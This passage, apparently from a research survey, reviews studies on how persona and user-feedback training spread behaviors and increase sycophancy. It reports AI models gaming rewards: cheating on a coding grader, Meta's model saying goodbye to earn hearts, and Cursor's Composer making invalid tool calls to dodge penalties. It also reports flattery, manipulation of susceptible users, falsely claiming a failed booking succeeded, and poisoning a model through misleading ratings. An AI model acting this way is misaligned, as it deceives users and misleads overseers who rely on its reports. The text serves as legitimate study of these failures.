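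Of the candidate explanations, Zhao and colleagues tested only training history for the goblin behavior. It had a large effect, but mainly when the model had already learned to mention goblins under the default prompt. OpenAI hasn't published how often its models mentioned goblins before the Nerdy reward.

The feedback loop that OpenAI described, in which one model's answers become training data for the next, could create that kind of history. No published experiment has tested the whole loop, but the one in the first row of the table tested part of it. Goblin examples under the default prompt were enough to bring goblin mentions to 46.4% under other prompts.

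The training method may matter too. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, while Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin behavior only by supervised fine-tuning. In a separate experiment, they used reinforcement learning on a coding task whose grader the model could fool. After training under a prompt that described an expert programmer, Qwen3-4B cheated on 50% of problems under that prompt and on 42% to 55% under three others, including one that told it not to cheat. (Adding a penalty for changes to the default persona nearly eliminated the cheating, as a later section describes.) Behavior learned through reinforcement learning can therefore spread to every prompt tested, but these experiments don't show whether it spreads more than behavior learned through supervised training, because the researchers didn't train the same behavior under the same prompt by both methods.

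*Countdown-Code* (2026) describes reward hacking that spread to a different coding test, and spread further after reinforcement learning. In Qwen3-8B, the reward hacking rate on that test was 3% after supervised fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. Because the reinforcement learning came after supervised fine-tuning, it's unclear how much of the increase was due to the method and how much to the additional training.

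The closest comparison of the two methods comes from Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They raised each of 24 traits, such as narcissism or cooperation, in three models of up to 120 billion parameters, and measured the effect on the other 23. They used either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, with an AI judge's score for the trait as the GRPO reward. The untargeted traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the targeted one, and this ratio was similar for every method. But the two methods affected different traits, and their patterns of side effects had a correlation of only 0.42. This suggests that reinforcement learning may not spread behavior further overall, but that supervised experiments are a poor guide to which side effects it will have. The study ran each combination only once, and it measured spread from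 trait to trait, not from prompt to prompt.

### Traits that come out together

Training on a persona's reward can also bring out a behavior that was never rewarded. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such links between behaviors in *Behavioral Couplings*. For one experiment, they wrote 1,000 documents about a fictional character called Ducky, who explains science in the style of a playful rubber duck and also discourages people from having human friends. They trained a model to predict these documents, mixed with ordinary web text. The model showed neither behavior afterward. Then they fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples of science explained in the rubber-duck style, and it began urging users to let their friendships fade.

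They repeated this with two other characters and two models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B. The untrained behavior appeared in 23% to 93% of answers to questions designed to reveal it. It never appeared in models trained on only the documents or only the fine-tuning examples. In Qwen3.5-9B, training a similar but different behavior, such as explaining science like a schoolteacher, produced the untrained behavior in at most 10% of answers.

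The links could also form a chain. When some documents connected rubber-duck explanations with discouraging friendships, and others connected discouraging friendships with recommending whisky, training the rubber-duck style led Qwen3.5-9B to recommend whisky in 64% of its answers. No single document mentioned both ducks and whisky, so a developer searching the training data would have trouble finding the source of the whisky recommendations.

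The linked behavior also appeared without fine-tuning, in 45% to 56% of answers, when a system prompt asked for the trained behavior. So a persona set entirely by text can carry unwanted traits as well.

The experiment made such links unusually easy to learn. All the documents about a character presented its two traits as belonging together. For one character, the researchers' instructions also specified that anyone who prefers an animal other than the owl prefers a tree other than the acacia. It's not surprising that the model linked acacias with owls but not with eagles. Ordinary training data is much messier, and the study doesn't show whether links form there in the same way.

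Hunter and colleagues provide some evidence that they do, having found links between traits that nobody had planted. For instance, training models to be more cooperative made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations on average. Training them to claim sentience strengthened their tendency toward self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations. But much of the change was unrelated to the trained trait. The side effects of a supervised run correlated at 0.58 with the average side effect of training on other traits. In Qwen3.5-9B, these general shifts closely matched the difference between the finished model and its pretrained version, as though almost any fine-tuning undid some of the training that had followed pretraining. A developer who finds that a cheerful persona has made a model less careful should therefore check whether a dull persona,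 trained for just as long, does the same.

### How well spread can be predicted

Zhao and colleagues present distance from the default as a way to rank training prompts by how narrow the habits trained under them will be, but not to predict how far a particular habit will spread. A company could use it to judge that a habit of mentioning goblins is more likely to spread from a secretary persona than from a homunculus persona, but not to conclude that goblins will appear in fewer than 1% of ordinary answers. The two models they studied, at 4 and 8 billion parameters, are also far smaller than commercial assistants.

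Measuring a few trained models may make it possible to forecast how far a behavior will spread in others. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, such as medicine, and tested them on others, such as home repairs. They applied the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% much as log-odds do, to the rates of such answers on the trained subject and on the others. For each pair of subjects, the transformed rates fell close to a straight line when plotted against each other, and the line was nearly the same across models, learning rates and amounts of training.

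The two-part illustration would produce such a line if training always split its effect between the shared and local terms in the same proportion. The slope would be the shared fraction, which is one half in the example above. For sycophancy, the measured slope was close to 1, as if the whole habit were shared. For unsafe answers, it was usually lower, and it fell further when the researchers trained only the last few layers. Changing the learning rate or penalizing large weights mostly moved models along the line, so when these changes made the habit spread less, it was only because the model had learned less of it.

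To test the line on a new model, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted it to four models and used it to predict the fifth. In the median case, the predictions explained 94% of the variation in sycophancy but only 67% of the variation in unsafe answers. These lines connect subjects, and no one has tested whether similar lines connect personas.

The findings of Hunter and colleagues also suggest that measurement predicts side effects better than theory does. The best predictor of a model's side effects was what the same training did to other models, with a correlation of 0.71 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.63 for GRPO. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions for supervised fine-tuning, based on a description of the experiment, had a correlation of only about 0.35.

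Predictions for individual users are even more speculative, because all of the persona experiments used fixed system prompts. A real user's context consists of a profile, a few memories and the conversation so far, and it changes from day to day. Adding "the user is vegetarian and works in insurance" to an ordinary prompt presumably shifts the model away from its default persona much less than telling it to be an angel does. If the Persona Hierarchy Model extends to such contexts, a habit rewarded for that user would be trained close to the default persona, where habits spread most easily to other users.

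## How personalization increases agreement with the user

Suppose Ana likes short answers and Ben likes long ones, so their rewards push a shared model in opposite directions on length. Both may still enjoy hearing that they are right. If most people do, their rewards will push the model toward agreeing with whoever is asking, even if those rewards differ in every other respect.

A reward model can learn to favor agreement when users hold opposite opinions, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Suppose Ana writes in her prompt that remote work makes people more productive, Ben writes in his that it makes them less productive, and each prefers answers that support their own view. Their preferences would contradict each other if the reward model's input included only the answers. But the input also includes the prompt, so favoring the answer that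 endorses the opinion in the prompt fits both people's choices. Even a dataset with equal numbers of people on each side of a debate can therefore teach a reward model to favor agreement.

Training can turn a small preference of this kind into a large change in behavior. The exact solution to the KL-penalized objective from the first section multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales. Suppose a user states a false belief, the starting model endorses it 20% of the time, and endorsements score 0.5 points higher than corrections. The trained model then endorses the belief 40% of the time with β = 0.5, and 65% of the time with β = 0.25.

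### When agreement is a mistake

Agreeing with a user is often the right thing to do. Suppose 80 of 100 users say something true and 20 say something false. A model that always follows the facts agrees with 80 of them, while a model that flatters everyone agrees with all 100. If researchers measured flattery by counting agreement, a model that contradicted everybody would score best.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, in which a model validates a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should correct, qualify or resist. The researchers, most of them at Meta, label each claim before looking at the model's response. The labels distinguish, for example, claims that evidence refutes, claims on which experts disagree, and claims about personal experience that nobody else can check. An AI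 grader then rates the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags any response that fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

A response can fail this test without explicitly agreeing with the user. In one example, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the sycophantic answer calls the science "complex and still debated". The grader agreed with the majority of three human raters on 92% of 299 responses, and with a panel of experts on 93% of another 99. Because it needs a reference judgment about each claim, it can't measure flattery in matters of taste or in much everyday advice.

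An assistant with memory can also agree inappropriately by confirming that a user told it something when it has no record of it. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants do this when, for example, a user refers to something they supposedly said last week.

### What people's choices reward

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether human preferences favor sycophancy by applying their grader to three public datasets in which people had chosen between answers. The table shows how often the preferred answer was more, equally or less validating than the other. The gap is the first figure minus the third.

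| Dataset | More | Equally | Less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, people picked the more validating answer 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. In the Bradley–Terry formula, 59% corresponds to a score gap of about 0.36 points, not far below the 0.5 in the example above. But these figures include many cases where the user was right. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 percentage points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, so some of the apparent preference for flattery comes from people preferring correct answers.

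When users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, people preferred the more validating answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, but preferred the less validating answer by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Community Alignment's annotators also preferred less validation, by 7.7 points, when users made unsupported claims about themselves.

The difference may come from how each project collected its data. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own messages. The HH-RLHF project asked paid workers to choose as if they had written the request. To study diverse values, the Community Alignment project recruited people in five countries. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief tends to prefer the answer that agrees with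 it. The Chatbot Arena result fits this conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

If the conjecture is right, it is a problem for personalized reward models, because they learn from choices in which the same person, such as Ana, writes the message and picks the answer. A pooled dataset can include judgments from people who don't share her mistakes, but a reward model trained only on her choices has no such check. The personalization tax may also have made it worse at judging reasoning.

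Reward models favor agreeing with the user on some questions and correcting the user on others. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or objected to a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled several answers from a language model and kept the one with the highest score, the model became more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. Whether a reward increases sycophancy overall therefore depends on which questions users ask.

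### Criteria that reward agreement by accident

The reward can also come from an AI judge that grades answers against written criteria, which for a persona might include supportiveness or empathy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how such criteria affect a model. They used an automated screen to select, from 3,602 values derived from real conversations, 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers. Then they had Claude Opus write grading criteria for each value, without mentioning sycophancy in the request.

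Some of the criteria rewarded agreement outright. The supportiveness criteria penalized answers that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony criteria rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers also prepared an opposite set of criteria for each value. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on each of the 40 sets, and once more with a neutral judge.

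After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasize a value agreed inappropriately with 39.88% of the test messages on average, compared with 36.93% for the models trained to suppress it. In all 20 pairs, the model trained to emphasize the value was more sycophantic. The average gap grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, so it was still widening when training stopped. The largest gap, 5.98 points, was for supportiveness.

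The model with the neutral judge scored 37.89%. Emphasizing a value added about 2 points and suppressing it removed about 1, so about a third of the average gap came from the suppressed models becoming less sycophantic. These effects are small, considering that the researchers had picked the values because they tend to reward agreement. A single small model also can't show how large the effect would be in a commercial assistant.

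The effects of 20 randomly chosen values on sycophancy went in both directions. Emphasizing "realistic expectations" or "clinical precision" made the model less sycophantic than suppressing it did, while emphasizing "self-expression" or "context-awareness" made it more sycophantic. Context-awareness is the closest of these to personalization. Its criteria rewarded tailoring tone, framing and content to "align with the user's evident worldview", which means changing the substance of an answer as well as its manner. One pair of training runs is weak evidence, but a company that writes criteria for adapting to users could easily include a similar phrase.

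### Training a model to be warm

OpenAI presents warmth as something users can adjust without affecting the substance of an answer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether training a model to be warmer makes it less accurate. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on the rewritten responses.

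Averaged over four sets of questions with checkable answers, the warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher than that of the original models. The increase was 8.6 points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, so some of these increases were large in relative terms.

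The researchers then added personal remarks to the questions. The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and narrowed to 5.24 when the user showed deference or admiration toward the model. The gap was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, and 12.1 when the user also made an emotional remark.

Only part of this gap is sycophancy. The warm models were already about 7 points worse when the user had expressed no belief. A wrong suggestion from the user widened the gap by roughly another 4 points, which is the better estimate of how much warmth training increased sycophancy.

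Fine-tuning in any style can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Shorter answers didn't explain the warm models' extra errors either, since adjusting for length left an increase of 6.99 points. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest one lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test, so a company that ran only those tests would probably have missed the increase in errors.

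The study used supervised fine-tuning and gave each model one warm character for all users. It therefore shows that training for one style can change the substance of a model's answers, but it doesn't show that training for warmth with some users would make answers to other users less accurate. A reward that scores accuracy alongside warmth might avoid some of the damage, which Ibrahim and colleagues suggest but didn't test.

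Putting the warmth instructions in a system prompt, without changing the weights, also tended to lower accuracy, but the drop was smaller and less consistent across models and tasks than with training. When the user made a wrong suggestion, the drop from prompting still reached 14 points in one model and 12 in another.

### Profiles and memories in the context

Text about the user can make a model more sycophantic without further training. In their third study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models messages designed to elicit inappropriate agreement with a fictional user, first without and then with a one-paragraph profile of that user in the system prompt. With the profile, inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increases ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.

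A profile that fit the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. A profile of another fictional user made little difference, so the presence of personal text alone doesn't explain the increase. When a long conversation about science, math and coding separated the fitting profile from the message, the increase fell to 3.87 points. That conversation on its own lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points, whereas conversations full of personal content raised it by 1.70 to 2.55 points, even when they belonged to a different user.

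These figures probably overstate what ordinary users would experience. The fictional users have unusually clear opinions, and an AI model wrote each message to invite agreement from one of them. Real profiles also contain much that is irrelevant to the question.

For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. They then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done anything wrong. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers without context, and the estimated change in percentage points when the model also received a student's conversations or a memory profile distilled from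 them.

| Model | No context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41 | no significant change | no significant change |

In the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarized, though it can't have contained more information about the student than they did. Jain and colleagues suspect that the difference came from the accompanying instruction to personalize the answer. If so, the instructions a product attaches to a memory may affect agreement as much as the memory's content. Some models also became more agreeable after conversations that contained nothing about the user, by 5 points in GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout.

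Jain and colleagues separately measured whether explanations of political issues reflected the student's views. Adding the student's conversations made no significant difference on average. But when the model could infer the student's views accurately, the explanations moved toward them by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Better personalization could therefore make this mirroring more common.

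Memory software can increase agreement with the user by recording what a user believed and leaving out why it was wrong. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson et al., 2026) simulated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, then asked models a related question. It measured how often a model that had originally answered correctly switched to the answer the misconception implied. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation, but 41.2% of the time when it received only notes extracted by Mem0, a commercial memory system. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 1.6% to 40.2%. The effect was far smaller on science questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to 3.5%.

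Bensal and colleagues varied the earlier conversation to see what the notes preserved. With Mem0, the average rate on moral questions was 43.7% when the simulated assistant had supported the misconception and 42.1% when the assistant had criticized it. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user had accepted the criticism and retracted the claim. So Mem0 apparently recorded the user's change of mind but not the assistant's objections. Extracting notes from the assistant's messages as well as the user's, or storing a summary instead of isolated facts, substantially reduced the problem.

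All of these effects come from text in the model's context, so they affect only that user unless a company trains the model on the resulting conversations or rewards it for pleasing people whose profiles are in its context.

### Whether personalization has to flatter

Jain and colleagues stress that a model can use what it knows about someone without agreeing with them. A good therapist adapts to the client but still tells them things they would rather not hear. The near-zero results for GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Opus suggest that at least some models can do this too, although GPT-5.1 already failed to suggest any fault in 41% of cases before it received context.

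The effect of personalization also depends on the model's role in the conversation. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models randomly generated user profiles and had an AI judge compare their answers with answers written without a profile. When users asked for personal advice, the judge found the personalized answer more emotionally validating in 66% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. But it found the personalized answer more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27% of pairs, so the models were generally more likely to question that view when they had a profile. On moral dilemmas, personalization made the models more comforting, but they blamed the user about as much as before.

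In debates, personalization made the models less firm. The judge rated the personalized reply as more open to the user's position in 70% of pairs, though this measure relies heavily on hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps", so it may partly reflect tone. A longer test measured whether a model abandoned its position over ten rounds of argument. A profile alone had no significant effect. But when the opponent argued from personal experience, the odds that the model had switched sides were about 2.4 times as high as with ordinary arguments.

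Kelley and Riedl also tested models on factual questions in law and philosophy, with users who insisted on a wrong answer. This pressure made the models less accurate, but adding a user profile generally didn't make them agree more often. In law, one model agreed with users' wrong answers 57.2% of the time with a profile and 67.8% without one. These results are the most direct evidence against the idea that personalization causes sycophancy.

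But these profiles described randomly chosen people, with an age, a job and a personality unrelated to the question. The mismatched profiles used by Bhattacharjee and colleagues were similarly irrelevant and also had little effect. The null result is therefore weak evidence about memories that record the user's beliefs on the subject under discussion, which produced the largest increases in Bensal and colleagues' study. Such memories could also help when the stored belief was correct, leading models to fix 72–87% of their wrong answers to the moral questions.

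Giving the model a personality, rather than telling it about the user's, also has mixed effects. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) tested 13 small models playing 275 characters, with users who stated an opinion and asked for agreement. In nine models, more agreeable characters agreed with users more often, with correlations of up to 0.87. In the largest model tested, GPT-OSS 20B, more agreeable characters agreed less. Playing a character, compared with playing none, reduced average agreement in nine models. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, agreed 36% of the time as an ordinary assistant and 5% of the time in character. The study counted agreement with any opinion, so some of that reduction may come from models disagreeing with reasonable ones.

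Personalization doesn't have to make a model flatter its users, and rewards for candor or precision can reduce flattery. How much a shared model flatters would depend on the balance between these rewards and those that favor agreement. A user who asks for a blunt assistant doesn't necessarily reward candor, since people who like bluntness may not want it applied to their own opinions.

But if most users' choices do favor agreement, even slightly, then in the two-part illustration from the previous section, training on Ana's reward and then on Ben's would raise the shared term for agreement both times, while their opposite tastes in length would largely cancel out. This is more plausible because Mukherjee and colleagues found that sycophancy trained on one subject carries over almost fully to others. However, none of these experiments trained a single model on the separate rewards of many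 users, so it is still an inference that Ana's and Ben's rewards would make the model more sycophantic toward Carla.

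## What happens when users' own ratings become the reward

Users' tastes can shape the shared weights without a separate reward model for each user. A company can train on the ratings that people leave in the product, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a ChatGPT answer.

Paid annotators usually compare two answers to somebody else's request, following the company's guidelines. Users rate a single answer to their own request, by whatever standard they like. Their ratings are free and plentiful, and a reward model trained without comparisons loses surprisingly little accuracy. When Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, split up the pairs in a public dataset and trained a reward model on single answers labeled good or bad, its accuracy at ranking pairs dropped by only 3%.

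A bigger problem is that the conversations people rate aren't typical of how they use the product. Users of Meta's chatbot can put a heart on an answer, and only about 0.1% of answers get one. Han and colleagues, who work at Meta, report that the hearts cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. A reward built from hearts mostly reflects what pleases people in those conversations, but it trains a model that everyone uses.

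A rating also records how an answer feels at the time, often before the user has acted on it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) examined over 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude. It used an automated classifier to flag conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that didn't reflect their own values. Flagged conversations got a thumbs-up more often than average, even when the user had apparently adopted a false belief because of the conversation. But ratings were well below average when the user had apparently acted against their own values, and those users often expressed regret. So the ratings seem to have reflected only the harm that users noticed. The study can't show how the same people would have rated a better answer.

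### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to a combination of changes, including ones to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data. Each had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. (The covariance law describes how one reward can weaken another in this way.)

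A modest change in reward weights can reverse which answer training favors, as in the earlier example with warmth and accuracy. OpenAI didn't publish the weights it used. It called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report a training run without the thumbs reward, so it's uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's tests before the launch generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. A small share of users got the new model in an A/B test and seemed to like it, but this was a poor check on the new reward because such tests rely partly on the same thumbs ratings. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

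The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, describes a clearer warning. The winning version of ChatGPT, known internally as HH, did well because users came back more often. The team responsible for its tone found it too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but management released it anyway. But OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing.

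Two days after completing the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. It then committed to blocking launches over problems with personality or honesty, even when the metrics look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its launch process and planned an optional early testing phase for users.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give long-term satisfaction more weight. That might help, depending on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. One possible measure is how often people return, but if the New York Times is right, that is what favored HH. The post also says OpenAI will offer more personalization, including a choice of default personalities.

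Some users wanted an agreeable model. When OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it every day. Fortune (2026) reported that some of them were protesting the decision, partly because they found GPT-4o's successor cold.

### Meta's reward for hearts

Meta tested a user-feedback reward more directly. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million answers to predict whether a user would give an answer a heart. Answers without a heart counted as negative examples, even though nearly all good answers get none. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The training reward for all three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

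| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. The smaller increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%.

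The model's goodbyes were a form of reward hacking. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. The most heavily trained version started ending conversations for no reason. In one example, it kept saying goodbye to a user who kept typing gibberish. As with ChatGPT's goblins, a behavior that accompanied the reward in one kind of conversation spread to others where it made no sense. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

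The heart reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals. Han and colleagues therefore considered it useful only for tone and style. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that training for a warm tone can itself make a model less accurate. Meta's final comparison of the three versions covered helpfulness, safety violations, mistaken refusals and hearts, but not factual accuracy or sycophancy.

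Han and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness. This resembles the conditional length reward that worked for math problems.

### Treating susceptible users differently

A model trained on annotators' feedback usually has no information about who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that annotators share. When users rate the answers themselves, the model can infer a good deal about each rater from that user's messages and profile.

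Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users to test whether it would learn to exploit them. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to give in to a harmful habit. Most rewarded sound advice, but some, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

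If the 2% of users who are susceptible always reward encouragement and the other 98% always reward caution, a model that is cautious with everyone pleases 98% of users, and one that encourages everyone pleases 2%. A model can please all of them by telling the two groups apart and encouraging only the susceptible users, so training on these ratings rewards it for doing that. If the model had to treat everyone alike, the majority's ratings would protect the susceptible users by making it cautious, but personalization removes that protection.

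In this case the behavior is dangerous partly because it is limited to susceptible users. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original. Even a test that sampled users in realistic proportions could easily miss the problem, because the average rate of harmful answers would rise by at most 2 percentage points and 13% of random samples of 100 users would include no susceptible user.

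Two attempts to prevent such behavior had mixed results. In the therapy setting, adding ordinary safety examples barely reduced the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it did improve benchmark scores, which could give a developer false confidence. In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the model stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking instead.

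The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how common such users are, because the researchers wrote the instructions that made them reward those answers. Sharma and colleagues found favorable ratings for worrying conversations, which suggests that some real users do reward answers that may harm them, but not that Claude learned to single them out.

### Exaggerated and misleading ratings

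Users can also shape a shared model by misreporting what they want. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, give an example in which people state how strongly they favor each of two answers, as shares that add up to 1. Suppose Ana gives the first answer 0.6 and the second 0.4, while everyone else gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The company combines these opinions by taking the lowest share that anyone gave each answer, then rescaling the results so they add up to 1. If everyone is honest, the first answer gets

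0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3

If Ana instead claims that her shares are 13/15 and 2/15, it gets

0.2 / (0.2 + 2/15) = 0.6

By exaggerating, Ana gets exactly the result she wanted, however many people disagree with her. This rule is unusually easy to exploit because it gives so much weight to whoever likes an answer least. Under a plain average, she would still gain by exaggerating, but much less. Even if she claimed to want only the first answer, she could raise its share only from 0.24 to 0.28 among ten people, and by 0.0004 among 1,000.

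Park and colleagues remove the incentive to misreport by charging each person for the harm their report does to others. The charge is how much farther the combined result is from everyone else's stated opinions than it would be if only those opinions counted. Honesty is then each person's best strategy, whatever the others report.

This requires people to report probabilities, which a thumbs-up button doesn't collect. It also assumes that people care only about the charge and how close the result is to their own opinion. Finally, somebody has to be able to collect the charge. Park and colleagues suggest a government tax or adjustments to annotators' pay, but neither would be practical for people who click a button in a free app.

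If a company trained a separate reward for each user, Ana would have less reason to exaggerate her ratings, because they would mainly affect the answers she gets. But some people may want to influence what a model tells others. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one user could do this using only prompts and ratings. The study simulated the feedback and trained open models with 7 billion parameters.

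When a tenth of 2,000 ratings were misleading, the main model chose a false claim about an invented animal on up to 65% of multiple-choice questions, compared with 5% before. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. In open-ended answers, false claims generally didn't appear at this scale, and they appeared in only 16% of answers even when half of 10,000 ratings were misleading. Insecure programming habits were easier to instill, appearing in 60% of open-ended coding answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings can more easily strengthen something a model already does than teach it a fact that contradicts what it has learned.

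In the multiple-choice tests, the number of misleading ratings mattered more than their share of the total. If this also holds for commercial models, millions of honest ratings may not cancel out a few hundred misleading ones. But Hillel and colleagues didn't test any commercial system, and a company could filter suspicious ratings or limit how many it uses from each account.

### Training on users' responses in 2026

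*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) is the clearest recent disclosure of this practice. It describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses to it. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

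Whether an edit survives is probably a better sign of quality than a heart, but Composer still learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of attempting risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it calculated the reward.

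Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are less forgiving than simulated tests, so each attempt at reward hacking effectively becomes a bug report. The argument is plausible for broken code, which programmers tend to notice, but much less convincing for flattery, since the people who tried the sycophantic version of GPT-4o before its launch seemed to like it.

Other signals can offset some of the bias in users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among up to 32 Claude answers to each of 360 artificial prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answers did not substantially change how often the answers encouraged users to give up their own judgment. The thumbs data alone would suggest a worse result, but the reward model still did little to discourage such answers.

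OpenAI's two accounts from 2025 leave unclear whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings remained part of ChatGPT's reward after the rollback. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organizations or types of work. Jackson and colleagues don't specify whether these would be separate models or a single model, which could apply one organization's habits to another's code.

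## Whether a core character survives further reward training

A company that offers a playful or blunt assistant usually promises that some behavior will stay the same, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT's safety rules. Leaving the safety training alone is not enough to keep that promise, because later rewards for playfulness or user satisfaction change the same weights that safety training shaped.

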